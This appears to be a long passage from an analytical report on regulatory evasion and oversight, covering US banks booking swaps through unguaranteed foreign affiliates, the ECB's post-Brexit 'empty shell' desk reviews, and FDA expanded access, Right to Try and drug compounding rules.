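In the €100 million swap example, the American bank's staff negotiate the trade in New York, and the German bank is registered with the CFTC as a dealer. At the time, whether the banks had to clear the swap, trade it on an open platform and exchange margin depended on which legal entity the contract named and whether that entity's obligations were guaranteed.

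| Party facing the German bank | Did the duties apply under the 2013 guidance? |
|---|---|
| The American bank itself | Yes |
| Its London affiliate, with a parent guarantee | Generally yes, though the CFTC might accept comparable foreign rules |
| Its London affiliate, without a guarantee | Generally no |

The German bank did not have to investigate whether an American company guaranteed the other party's side of the swap. In footnote 563 of the guidance, the CFTC agreed that a foreign dealer could rely on the other party's written statement that none did.

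The CFTC had tried to stop banks from relabelling their guarantees. J.P. Morgan argued that the term "guarantee" should not cover keepwells and liquidity puts, which are promises to keep an affiliate solvent or supplied with cash. The CFTC rejected this, writing that "the substance, rather than the form" of the arrangement mattered. But it applied that principle only to formal arrangements, so a parent that promised nothing in writing fell outside the definition, however likely it was to pay.

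Another part of the guidance covered affiliates that used offsetting trades to pass the gains and losses on their swaps back to the United States. This was closer to a test of who bore the risk, but the CFTC said the category generally would not include swap dealers or their affiliates, which did most of the business.

Citi had warned the CFTC in August 2012 that American firms might have to stop guaranteeing their foreign subsidiaries to stay competitive. Citi was arguing against the rule, since the subsidiaries would then need more capital and staff of their own abroad. Eight senators on the other side of the debate wrote to the CFTC that market pressure makes parents stand behind their affiliates even without an explicit guarantee.

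A former bank official told Levinson that Edward Rosen, the banks' lead lawyer, asked on a call in 2012 what would happen if the banks stopped guaranteeing the trades, but Rosen said the idea came up only after the CFTC issued its final guidance. Greenberger (2018), in *Too Big to Fail U.S. Banks’ Regulatory Alchemy*, reports that the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the dealers' trade association, privately sent its members standard wording for removing guarantees in August 2013, about a month after the guidance. Greenberger is a law professor who once ran the CFTC's trading and markets division, and his paper openly argues against the banks.

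Banks needed their clients' consent to change existing contracts. Some clients objected, including a hedge fund whose lawyer wanted either the strongest company in the group as counterparty or compensation for the added risk. JP Morgan told another hedge fund to sign or find a different bank, according to that fund's lawyer, and the fund signed. Michael Beaton, a derivatives lawyer who worked with many international banks, estimated that the five largest American banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014.

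### Trades that vanished from the American figures

Analysts noticed the change in trading data before most people knew about the contracts. Levinson, citing ISDA, reported that American banks' monthly volume in the inter-dealer market for euro interest rate swaps fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. ISDA's *Cross-Border Fragmentation of Global Derivatives* (2015) contains almost the same numbers, but in euros, at €1,156 billion and €127 billion. August 2014 was close to the lowest point, and by December the volume had recovered to €341 billion.

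Levinson found that American banks were trading as actively as before, despite the fall of almost 90 per cent. The figures sorted trades by the region of the legal parties. When a bank replaced its own name with that of an unguaranteed London affiliate, the trade therefore appeared as European business, even if the same traders had negotiated it with the same client.

ISDA's *Cross-Border Fragmentation of Global Interest Rate Derivatives* (2016) covers the market through the end of 2015, and its monthly averages fit this account fairly well.

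| Euro interest rate swaps, monthly average | January–September 2013 | October 2013–December 2015 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trades involving an American dealer | €1,010 billion | €298 billion | −70.5% |
| Trades between European dealers | €1,990 billion | €2,480 billion | +25% |
| Whole market | €3,022 billion | €2,815 billion | −6.9% |

Trades involving American dealers fell by about €710 billion a month, while trades between European dealers rose by €490 billion. The market as a whole shrank only a little. These averages can't prove that American banks were still making the trades through foreign affiliates, because they would look the same if German and French banks had taken the business. The case that American banks changed the booking entity also rests on what traders and regulators told Levinson, and on Greenberger's account of the CFTC's discovery that American staff were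 arranging and executing swaps in the United States before the bank assigned the swaps to a foreign subsidiary. Benos and colleagues used data on individual transactions and also found that inter-dealer trading in euro swaps moved from the United States to Europe, which they considered consistent with dealers trying to avoid the duty to trade on open platforms.

It is harder to say how much of the fall came from removing guarantees. The biggest monthly drop came in October 2013, when the CFTC's rules for trading platforms took effect. Volume involving American dealers fell from €1,001 billion in September to €358 billion, while trading between European dealers rose by €928 billion. But Levinson says most banks pushed to change their contracts after Gensler left the CFTC at the end of 2013. Some European dealers may therefore have stopped dealing with American banks before those banks removed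 most of the guarantees.

In dollar swaps, by contrast, average monthly volume involving American dealers rose by 8 per cent over the same period, although the same American rules applied. The market for dollar swaps is centred on the United States, so dealers who moved a dollar trade abroad to avoid the rules would have lost access to many other traders. Dealers in euro swaps already had a larger market in Europe.

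### The banks' reasons for moving

Bank executives told Levinson that they removed guarantees because European trading venues were refusing to admit American banks. Good evidence supports this explanation. Any electronic platform that gave American firms access had to register with the CFTC and follow its rules, and ISDA reports that many foreign platforms chose not to register. In a December 2013 ISDA survey, described by Markets Media, 68 per cent of respondents said they had reduced or stopped trading with American firms since the platform rules took effect. ISDA represents dealers and opposed parts of the rules, but the sudden shift in October also supports the executives' explanation.

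The executives also said that international clients were threatening to take their business to foreign banks. The G20, a group of large economies, had agreed in 2009 to move standard derivatives onto exchanges or electronic platforms by the end of 2012, where appropriate. The United States did so well before Europe, and in 2016 ISDA did not expect the European Union's requirement to take effect until 2018. For several years, a European client could therefore avoid the American requirements by choosing a different bank.

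The third argument was that removing guarantees made the parent safer. In mid-2014 the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a banking lobby, gave its members a memo on how to answer regulators who asked about the practice. According to the memo, removing guarantees "reduces the perceived transmission of risk" to the American financial system, and regulators should encourage it.

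The first two arguments are reasons for a bank to move trades even if it has no objection to open trading, but the risk may not move with the trades. If the American bank keeps its German client by booking the €100 million swap in London, it has a good commercial reason, but American taxpayers may still face the same danger.

### Who would pay in a crisis

SIFMA had a point about the law, since a parent that hasn't guaranteed its affiliate's trades has fewer legal debts in a crisis. If the London affiliate fails, the German bank has a claim against the affiliate, and it can pursue the parent in New York only if the parent guaranteed the trade. AIG's guarantee made it liable for its subsidiary's losses, and AIG avoided default only with more than $112.5 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and nearly $70 billion more from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. Lehman Brothers,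 the investment bank that went bankrupt the same month, had guaranteed some of the swaps of its European subsidiary, which held nearly 130,000 derivatives contracts when it collapsed.

But a parent may decide to pay anyway, as Citigroup did for its structured investment vehicles in 2007. The CFTC gave another example in its guidance. In 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns lent money to two failing hedge funds it sponsored in the Cayman Islands, although it had no legal duty to support them. The funds filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards. Bear Stearns had put its own money at risk, and the funds' creditors still couldn't count on being paid in full.

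Prices are some evidence of what clients expected. The CFTC had argued that a guarantee was an integral part of a swap because, without it, the market would not trade with the affiliate on the same terms, if at all. By that reasoning, clients who gave up guarantees should have demanded better prices, but investors told Levinson that the premiums they paid were largely unaffected.

One explanation is that the clients expected the parent to rescue its affiliate regardless of the contract, in which case removing the guarantee was regulatory arbitrage in Fleischer's sense. But they may have judged the London affiliates strong enough on their own or, like JP Morgan's hedge fund client, had little room to bargain. A few investors' recollections of prices aren't enough to establish which explanation is right.

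The eight senators had suggested better ways to judge whether a parent would let an affiliate fail. They wanted the CFTC to consider whether the two companies shared a name, employees or officers, what limits applied to dealings between them, and whether clients had received an explicit warning that no guarantee existed. They also asked whether the foreign country had a workable procedure for winding up a failed bank. A parent would find it hard to abandon an affiliate that trades under its name and through its staff. The CFTC included none of these factors in its definition of a guarantee.

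### Whether this was evasion

Section 2(i) let the CFTC reach foreign activities that broke its anti-evasion rules. Before the guidance was final, the industry recommended that the CFTC use this power instead of broad rules. Goldman Sachs wanted it used against foreign affiliates that avoided registration, and the Institute of International Bankers, which represents foreign banks in the United States, wanted it used against empty foreign companies that passed their risk back. The CFTC refused to limit its reach to cases of evasion.

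After banks began removing guarantees, SIFMA told them in its memo that the practice should not count as evasion. Rosen similarly told Reuters that the banks had followed the law and the CFTC's stated policy. Greenberger calls the practice a self-evident evasion, especially where American staff executed the trades in the United States.

Greenberger has the better case on the substance, but the CFTC had made it very hard to act on. It had announced that swaps without a guarantee were generally outside the rules and had let dealers rely on a written statement to that effect. A bank accused of evasion could cite footnote 563 in its defense. Regulators can use anti-evasion powers more easily against a scheme they did not foresee than against one their own guidance appears to allow.

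### American attempts at repair

CFTC staff first focused on where the traders worked. In late 2013 they said in an advisory that foreign dealers had to follow the American rules for individual trades if they regularly used people in the United States to arrange, negotiate or execute those trades. The rules would have applied to the €100 million swap, because the bank's staff negotiated it in New York.

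In December 2013, three industry groups, ISDA, SIFMA and the Institute of International Bankers, sued to have the whole guidance set aside (JD Supra, 2014). The guidance remained the CFTC's policy for several more years, but the advisory had little effect. According to Mondaq, the CFTC effectively suspended the advisory through a series of no-action letters, in which a regulator promises not to enforce a requirement for the time being.

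In May 2016 the CFTC adopted a margin rule that no longer depended on the guarantee alone. It also covered a foreign dealer if its American parent had to include the dealer in its consolidated accounts, so the London affiliate is covered even if its contracts don't mention the parent. This test is harder to avoid because a bank can quickly delete a guarantee from a contract, but has to give up financial control of a subsidiary to remove it from its accounts.

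The margin rule, though, covered only collateral for swaps that did not go through a clearing house. It did not change the duties to clear swaps and trade them openly. The euro swaps in ISDA's figures had all gone through a clearing house, LCH.Clearnet, so the rule did nothing to bring them back onto American platforms.

In October 2016 the CFTC proposed using the same consolidation test to decide which foreign affiliates would have to count all their dealing towards the registration threshold. The proposal also dealt with trades that American staff arranged for foreign entities. Greenberger believes it would have closed both loopholes completely. The CFTC had not adopted it when the presidency changed in January 2017, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell confirms that it never did.

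The next commission chose a narrower approach. In July 2020, it voted three to two to approve the CFTC's *Cross-Border Application of the Registration Thresholds and Certain Requirements* (2020), which took effect on 13 November 2020, according to JD Supra (2020). Swaps with a parent guarantee still count towards registration, and the rule created a new category, the significant risk subsidiary, for some affiliates without one. *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert* describes this as a large foreign subsidiary of a large American company that deals in swaps abroad. The category excludes subsidiaries that face comparable capital and margin requirements at home or belong to a group that the Federal Reserve supervises as a whole.

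The last condition excludes the banks that caused the dispute. The Federal Reserve supervises Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley as whole groups, so none of their London affiliates can be a significant risk subsidiary. Mondaq also reports that the rule gives "full relief" for trades that foreign companies arrange, negotiate or execute in the United States, and defines a guarantee as requiring "explicit recourse" to an American company. If the American bank negotiated the €100 million swap in New York and booked it through an unguaranteed London affiliate, neither the new category nor the location of its staff would bring the trade under the rule.

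There is a reasonable argument for this. The Federal Reserve can examine the whole group, including the London company, and make the parent hold capital against losses anywhere in it. The cost of applying a second set of American rules to a London company that already follows British ones may exceed the benefit. The rule also replaced guidance with "binding and enforceable rules" (Stump, 2020, *Statement of Commissioner Dawn D. Stump Regarding Final Rule*), which give firms more certainty about their obligations.

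Although capital supervision may protect the parent from a failure in London, it doesn't make dealers show their prices on an open platform or compete for customers, which Dodd-Frank was also meant to do. One of the two commissioners who voted against the rule wrote, in a statement published by the CFTC (2020), that it "opens a gaping hole" in federal regulation. In 2013 the CFTC had refused to treat a guarantee from a bank holding company as sufficient reason to exempt a swap, citing AIG's collapse. By 2020 the majority was willing to rely on the Federal Reserve for affiliates without guarantees.

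### The European Central Bank and "empty shells"

The United Kingdom's departure from the European Union's single market raised the same problem for European supervisors. International banks in London needed companies inside the Union to keep serving clients there. A bank could meet this requirement on paper by having a Frankfurt company sign the contracts while traders in London went on managing them. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, said in 2018 that it expected such companies to keep control of the risks they took on and would not tolerate "empty shells".

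Most banks fell well short of this, so in May 2020 the ECB began to examine them desk by desk. A trading desk is a team that handles one type of product, such as euro interest rate swaps. For each important desk, supervisors checked whether the European company had suitable governance and people able to manage the risk locally.

The first phase covered 264 desks at seven institutions. The ECB reported in May 2022 that about 70 per cent of the desks used back-to-back booking. Suppose the Frankfurt company agrees a swap with a French manufacturer and immediately makes the opposite swap with its London affiliate. When interest rates move, Frankfurt's loss on one contract matches its gain on the other, and London's traders manage the risk. This works as long as the London affiliate pays. If the affiliate fails, Frankfurt still owes the manufacturer and may have no staff who know how to manage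 the position.

About another 20 per cent were split desks, where a smaller copy of the London desk, based in the euro area, manages part of the risk that arises there. The ECB concluded that the banks did not yet have full control of their own balance sheets. It also worried that local managers have less reason to watch a trade closely when both its risk and its revenue go to another company.

The ECB did not require every desk to move. Bloomberg's *ECB Says 21% of Trading Desks in Brexit Bank Review Face Action* (2022) reports that about a fifth of the desks "warranted targeted supervisory action". IFR's *ECB targets 56 trading desks in “empty shells” clampdown* gives the number as 56 and names the eight banks under scrutiny: the five American banks from the swaps dispute, Barclays, HSBC and UBS. One of the eight had received its instructions before the review began.

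For the desks that mattered most, the ECB planned to issue binding decisions to individual banks. It could require a head of desk with clear reporting lines and pay that depended on the desk's results, more staff or more senior staff in the euro area, or better systems for managing risk there. To meet demands like these, a bank has to hire or move people and give them real authority over the trades, rather than edit a contract.

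The ECB also had an advantage over the CFTC because the banks needed a licensed company in the euro area to reach their clients, and the ECB could set conditions for that company. The CFTC was trying to extend its rules to London affiliates whose clients were often happy to deal outside the United States.

Even so, the process was slow. The ECB had meant to issue its binding decisions by the end of 2022, but they took longer, as Oman Observer's *ECB gives banks final post-Brexit orders* reports. The largest international banks had by then moved about €1.6 trillion of assets to companies under the ECB's direct supervision, compared with the €1.2 trillion agreed in 2018. A lot of business had therefore arrived on the European companies' books, but the total doesn't show how much of it people in the euro area were managing, because a back-to-back trade adds to the Frankfurt company's assets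 while the traders stay in London.

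## Access to unapproved drugs: trials, expanded access and Right to Try

In the early 1960s, an American drug company got a medicine to thousands of patients before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it for sale. The law required a review before a company sold a new drug, but almost none before it gave the drug to doctors for research. Unlike the American banks that escaped the swaps rules by changing which company signed a contract, the drug company didn't have to restructure anything.

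### Thalidomide as an "investigational" drug

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency, reviewed the application. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept objecting because she found the evidence of safety inadequate. Late in 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

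Kelsey's veto held, but it applied only to sales. The law exempted drugs that a company sent to qualified experts for investigation, and it didn't require the company to show the FDA a research plan first. Merrell's sales staff recruited many of these experts and told them they didn't have to report their results. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 of those women later reported babies with deformities.

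These figures are probably too low, because record-keeping was poor. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, an account from the survivors' side, puts the total at 5 million doses. It also says the FDA at first wrongly told newspapers that no American woman who took the drug had given birth to an affected baby. The veto still prevented far more harm than the exemption allowed, since thalidomide injured thousands of babies in countries where it was on general sale. But 20,000 patients is a lot for an unapproved drug, and an AI developer's restricted release to selected users can similarly reach many people.

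Senator Estes Kefauver used the news to revive a drug bill that was losing momentum, and Congress passed it in October 1962. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer start selling it just because 60 days had passed. The law also let the FDA set conditions for research. Under the agency's 1963 rules, a company had to file its animal results, research plan and investigators' qualifications before testing a drug on people. Doctors had to keep records and, with some exceptions, obtain patients' consent.

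Congress and the FDA had therefore extended the review to research and required it before a drug's first use in humans rather than its first sale. The company's filing is now called an investigational new drug application, or IND. A trial can start 30 days after the FDA receives the IND unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops the research.

### The conditions for expanded access

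These rules left out seriously ill patients who couldn't join a trial. Refusing them all would also have carried risks. The archived summary *Thalidomide* records that in the 1990s, when demand for the drug returned for other illnesses, the FDA official Janet Woodcock warned that severe restrictions might spread its use through buyers' clubs and pill-sharing. A lawful exemption at least lets regulators see who is taking a drug.

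Expanded access is the regulated use of an unapproved drug to treat patients outside a clinical trial. The FDA's rules allow it on three scales. A doctor can request a drug for a single patient, with a faster procedure for emergencies. An intermediate-size programme covers a larger group, often tens or hundreds of people. A treatment programme allows widespread use, usually while the company is finishing its trials or waiting for a decision on approval.

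All three categories of expanded access require the patient to have a serious or immediately life-threatening illness and no satisfactory alternative. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and access must not interfere with trials that could support the drug's approval. The FDA wants more evidence as a programme grows, since a mistake in a treatment programme, the largest category, could harm thousands of people.

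An ethics committee must also review the treatment, although for a single patient the chair's agreement is enough. In an emergency, the doctor can treat first and notify the committee within five working days. The patient must give informed consent where possible. According to *Let It Grow*, a summary of FDA guidance by the law firm AGG, companies must report serious unexpected reactions, file annual reports and summarise the results when treatment ends.

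The rules also limit what companies can charge. With the FDA's permission, a company can recover only its direct costs, such as making and shipping the drug, though companies running larger programmes can add some administrative costs. Without this limit, a company could use expanded access to start selling early and would have less reason to finish its trials.

A programme announced in November 2026 for NG01, a cell therapy for progressive multiple sclerosis, follows this pattern. Its developer, NeuroGenesis Bio (2026), said the programme would start at the University of Miami and treat patients who couldn't join the company's formal trials. Treating them should therefore not make it harder to recruit for the next trial, which the company expected to begin in the first half of 2027. A family's $500,000 gift was helping to pay for the programme.

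### What a 99 per cent approval rate means

The FDA allows nearly every request for a single patient. The table uses data for fiscal year 2023, the latest in the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. It combines new applications with treatment plans added to existing ones, for both drugs and biological products.

| Type of request, fiscal 2023 | Received | Allowed | Share allowed |
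|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single patient, emergency | 793 | 793 | 100% |
| Single patient, other | 1,549 | 1,521 | 98.2% |
| Intermediate-size programme | 41 | 35 | 85.4% |
| Treatment programme | 15 | 13 | 86.7% |

The FDA's overall approval rate for expanded access requests has hardly changed in a decade. RAPS's *FDA Approved Nearly All Expanded Access Requests* reports 98.9 per cent for fiscal 2013 and 99.3 per cent for 2014. With so few refusals, it's reasonable to suspect that the review is a formality.

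But a request reaches the FDA only after a doctor has decided the drug is worth trying and the company has agreed to supply it, which the FDA can't force it to do. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org (*No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim*, 2026) that companies refuse far more often than the agency does. The approval rate therefore doesn't show how many patients who want an unapproved drug get one.

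The FDA can also change a treatment plan instead of refusing it. POZ, an HIV magazine, reports that when regulators did not approve a request automatically, they often suggested a different dose. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA commissioner, told Congress in 2017 that the agency made meaningful changes to about 10 per cent of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, reviewers would refuse about ten and change about 100. The 10 per cent figure is the agency's own estimate, and it doesn't show whether the changes helped patients.

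Some changes would be difficult for anyone but the FDA to suggest. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a New York University group on access to unapproved drugs, told FactCheck.org that the agency can use confidential data from trials and other expanded access patients. A patient's doctor may not know that a drug damaged patients' livers in an unpublished trial, for instance, but an FDA reviewer who does can ask for a lower dose or extra blood tests.

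The FDA also refuses more often when a request covers more people. Between fiscal 2019 and 2023 it received 350 requests for intermediate-size and treatment programmes and allowed 313, or 89 per cent. Of the 28 single-patient requests it refused in 2023, 20 were for biological products, which made up a small share of the total. On an archived page, *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data Archive FY 14*, the agency said it had refused some earlier requests for such products because they were unreasonable for the patients involved or because it lacked the information to decide. Refusals would probably be spread more evenly across types of request if reviewers were approving them without reading them.

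The review also takes little time. Lurie told a Senate committee in 2016 that the FDA usually granted emergency requests immediately by phone and handled the others in a median of four days. The agency has since simplified the single-patient form, which now takes about 45 minutes to complete. With so little work involved, few doctors would go to much trouble to avoid the review.

### Convalescent plasma in 2020

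The first months of the Covid-19 pandemic strained a review process designed for individual patients. Doctors hoped that antibodies in plasma, the liquid part of blood, from recovered patients would help people who were still sick. In late March 2020, the FDA began allowing doctors to request this plasma for one patient at a time. Emergency single-patient applications for biological products rose from 141 in fiscal 2019 to 6,292 in fiscal 2020. The FDA does not explain the increase, but plasma is the most likely reason.

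In April the FDA allowed a national expanded access programme led by the Mayo Clinic. More than 90,000 patients had received plasma by the time it closed at the end of August, shortly after the agency issued an emergency authorisation. The programme gave hospitals a treatment to offer when they had few others, and it provided safety data on tens of thousands of people. But it had no untreated control group, so it couldn't show whether plasma saved lives.

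The Mayo researchers instead compared patients who had received plasma with different antibody levels. Among about 3,000 patients, 22 per cent of those given high-antibody plasma died within 30 days, compared with 30 per cent of those given low-antibody plasma. The difference suggested a benefit, but the groups may have differed in other ways. When the FDA announced the emergency authorisation, its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, claimed that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. He had mistaken a relative difference between subgroups for an absolute one, and soon acknowledged the error.

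Evidence from RECOVERY, a later British trial, was much clearer. The trial randomly assigned more than 11,500 hospital patients to receive plasma with usual care or usual care alone, and 24 per cent of each group died within 28 days. Plasma made no measurable difference to hospital patients in general, though the result didn't rule out a benefit for particular groups or for people treated earlier.

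American trials of plasma struggled to find enough patients. A patient who joined one might have had a 50 per cent chance of getting a placebo, while a hospital in the Mayo programme could guarantee plasma. If one in 20 of the programme's patients had joined a randomised trial instead, that trial would have had about 4,500 participants, several times more than the largest American plasma trials enrolled.

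The expanded access programme was not solely to blame, because many hospitals had no trial to offer and outbreaks sometimes faded before researchers could recruit. But the rule against interfering with trials is hard to apply one patient at a time, because no single patient determines whether a trial succeeds. The FDA would have had to limit the whole programme or require hospitals to randomise patients where they could. Either measure would have denied some people a possible treatment during an emergency.

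### Weight-loss drugs and the shortage exemption

Expanded access starts with a request to the FDA, but a compounding pharmacy can supply a medicine without making one. Compounding means mixing or altering a drug's ingredients for a particular patient, for example by making a liquid for someone who can't swallow a pill. The FDA doesn't review compounded drugs for safety or effectiveness. Pharmacies generally can't mass-produce copies of approved drugs, but they can make copies when the FDA declares a shortage.

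In 2022 the FDA declared shortages of semaglutide, the ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, and tirzepatide, the ingredient in Mounjaro and Zepbound. According to CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*, compounders attracted millions of patients with much lower prices. The shortage exemption worked as intended, since patients could get medicines that the manufacturers couldn't supply enough of. It also created a large business that depended on the shortage continuing.

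The FDA removed tirzepatide from its shortage list in 2024 and semaglutide in 2025, according to Health Law Advisor's *FDA Proposal Would Leave Semaglutide, Tirzepatide, and Liraglutide Off 503B Bulks List* (2026). Large compounders registered with the FDA, known as outsourcing facilities, mostly stopped making copies. Many smaller, state-licensed pharmacies continued under another exemption, which lets them alter an approved drug when the prescriber decides that the change makes a "significant difference" for an individual patient. Some added a vitamin to the injection.

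This is a test of substance, because adding a vitamin doesn't justify copying a drug if the vitamin makes no difference to the patient. But the pharmacy relies on a prescriber's statement that the change matters, much as foreign swap dealers could rely on their clients' statements about guarantees. A telehealth company can give doctors a sentence that satisfies the test and have them select it for every patient.

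In 2026 the FDA first concentrated on advertising. It sent telehealth companies 30 warning letters in March (BioSpace, *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s*) and another 25 in June (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats*, 2026). Some of the companies had implied that their products were the same as approved drugs or came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy".

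On 18 September the agency challenged the use of the exemption itself in a letter to Empower Pharmacy in Houston. Mondaq's *FDA Warning Letter To Empower Pharmacy* (2026) reports that inspectors found some prescriptions with no statement of a significant difference and others that repeated the same statement word for word. It also reports volumes so large that the FDA called the differences from the approved drugs "pretextual". The agency compared records across many patients, which revealed a pattern that no single prescription could have shown.

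The letter makes accusations that no court has ruled on. Empower told CBS News that it had already fixed many of the problems. In a separate lawsuit brought by Eli Lilly, which makes tirzepatide, Empower denies selling sham personalised products. Darshan Kulkarni, a pharmacy lawyer, expected compounders to change how they distinguish their products rather than stop making them immediately. If he is right, pharmacies will write more varied justifications, and the FDA will have to find out whether the doctors believe them.

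In spring 2026 the FDA (2026) also proposed keeping semaglutide, tirzepatide and a similar drug, liraglutide, off the list of ingredients that outsourcing facilities can use outside a shortage. But the proposal doesn't apply to state-licensed pharmacies, as the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding's *FDA moves to exclude three GLP-1s from 503B compounding* pointed out. Those are the pharmacies that kept making the drugs after the shortages ended.

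The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, then relaxed enforcement for other products. FDA scientists had urged caution about several unapproved peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people take for wellness, but an advisory committee voted in July to let pharmacies compound six of them. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), HHS knew the scientists' objections might delay or prevent FDA action, so it issued its own policy at the end of October.

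In its *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026), HHS promised not to act against pharmacies and doctors who compound the listed peptides under its conditions. It cited strong public interest and the lack of approved products. National Law Review's *HHS Draws New Lines for Peptide Compounding* (2026) reports that the conditions include ingredients from FDA-registered manufacturers and certificates of testing. These conditions may make the policy safer than an uncontrolled market. But the policy weakens the reviewers' veto without changing the law, for as long as HHS chooses not to enforce it, much as the CFTC's no-action letters suspended its advisory on swaps.

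### Right to Try

Some patients wanted to get unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that terminally ill patients had no constitutional right to drugs that had passed only early testing. Campaigners then turned to state legislatures, and the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian group in Arizona, says it helped pass 41 state laws. In 2018 Congress passed the federal Right to Try Act.

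Patients qualify for Right to Try if they have a life-threatening illness, have exhausted approved treatments and can't join a trial. They must give written consent, and the company must agree to supply the drug. The drug must have completed Phase 1, the first stage of human testing, and the company must still be developing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, a drug under a clinical hold doesn't qualify. So although the FDA can't refuse an individual patient, it can block this route for everyone by putting the drug's research on hold.

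Right to Try doesn't require approval from an ethics committee either, and companies have lighter reporting duties. In their annual summary, they tell the FDA how many doses they supplied, how many patients they treated and what serious adverse events they know of. Pink Sheet's *Passive Adverse Event Approach Is Key Facet Of US FDA's Right-To-Try Rule* reported that under the proposed version of the reporting rule, companies would not have to look for adverse events.

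Few companies have used Right to Try. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. The agency doesn't publish the number of patients, so total use is unknown. President Donald Trump has claimed that the law saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence. In a survey of 238 American community oncologists, 46 per cent had tried to use expanded access and 14 per cent Right to Try.

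The simplest explanation is that the need for FDA permission, which Right to Try removed, had blocked few patients. A company that hopes to sell its drug will eventually need the FDA's approval, so it has little reason to avoid the agency earlier. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson both say that they support FDA oversight when they provide unapproved drugs outside trials. The company's consent is harder to get, and neither expanded access nor Right to Try guarantees it. *Why You Can't Use Your Right to Try*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about 13 million Americans have a terminal or serious illness, while the FDA grants only about 2,000 expanded access requests a year.

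Companies may refuse because they have made only enough of the drug for their trials, because they can't profit from supplying it under either route, or because they worry that a very sick patient's death will count against the drug. Congress tried to address this last concern by limiting how the FDA can use outcomes from Right to Try patients, and the agency has not used such data in reviewing any of the 21 reported drugs. Companies still rarely take part, so fear of the FDA's reaction is probably not the main obstacle, although a death could also frighten investors.

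Supporters of Right to Try have a serious argument even if the law has achieved little. A person with six months to live can't wait five years for a trial to finish, and a regulator who blocks a useful drug also causes deaths. Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, another libertarian group, supported the 2018 law and still defends the idea, though he now says the law failed. He told FactCheck.org that the campaign raised awareness of expanded access and pushed the FDA to simplify its form. Bateman-House, who is more critical of Right to Try, agrees that it probably taught some patients about an option they already had.

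Critics answer that patients need good information to make a real choice. A Phase 1 trial often involves only a few dozen people and mainly tests safety and dosage, so passing it is weak evidence that a drug works. A patient could spend their remaining months suffering side effects from a useless treatment. The American Society of Clinical Oncology supports access to unapproved drugs with adequate protections, but it opposes Right to Try laws because it thinks they remove protections without improving access.

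### Montana and other states

Several states have gone further. Montana's Senate Bill 535, passed in 2025, lets licensed centres offer treatments that have completed Phase 1 trials to patients with any condition. Reason's *Montana is trying to break the FDA's monopoly on experimental treatments* (2026) reports that a provider must recommend the treatment, the patient must give informed consent and a private review board must approve it. Companies can set their own prices.

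Letting companies set their own prices changes their incentives. Under the federal law, a company gives up trial supplies and at best recovers its costs. Under Montana's law, a small company could earn money from a treatment without ever completing the trials needed for FDA approval. A company that can already sell its treatment has less reason to find out whether it works, and poor results could hurt sales. Supporters say the law will bring patients cheaper treatments that would be unprofitable if they required large trials.

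Montana has replaced the FDA's permission with review by a board, so the board's independence is important. Niklas Anzinger, who founded a biotech hub in Honduras and wants Montana to attract biotech companies, worked with an industry group to draft the law. He also chose the members of the only active board, who decide which treatments those companies can offer. The board may still judge treatments carefully, and Anzinger describes the system as controlled and subject to oversight.

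The board cleared its first treatment in August 2026, a combination of sound and an antihistamine meant to reverse hearing loss. MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reports that at least ten submissions are expected over the next year. Hearing loss isn't usually fatal, so supporters can't argue that patients will die waiting for approval. They have to rely on the broader claim that adults should be free to judge medical risks for themselves. Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist, compared the programme to gambling. Reason replied that regulators also gamble with patients' health when they restrict a drug that might help.

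Other states have passed narrower laws. Oklahoma's law covers personalised treatments for people with serious conditions. It also prevents families from inheriting a patient's treatment debts (Bartlesville Radio, *Right to Try, Oklahoma Style*, 2026). Wyoming now lets doctors provide some unapproved stem cell treatments (K2 Radio, *Wyoming Is Part of a Small but Growing 'Medical Freedom' Trend*). In Florida, qualified podiatrists can use certain unapproved cell and tissue products if they tell patients in writing (National Law Review, *Key Health Care Takeaways from Florida's 2026 Legislative Session*, 2026). A bill in Congress would create a federal route to individualised treatments (Rossmann, *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*, 2026).

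State legislators can change the rules for doctors and clinics, but they can't repeal the federal ban on shipping unapproved drugs across state lines. The law firm Goodwin (2026) sees Montana as a possible test of the FDA's traditional role. A company that makes its treatment elsewhere and sends it to a Montana clinic could meet every state requirement and still break federal law. Whether Montana has opened a way around the FDA therefore depends partly on whether the agency decides to enforce its rules there.

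## Off-label prescribing and promotion

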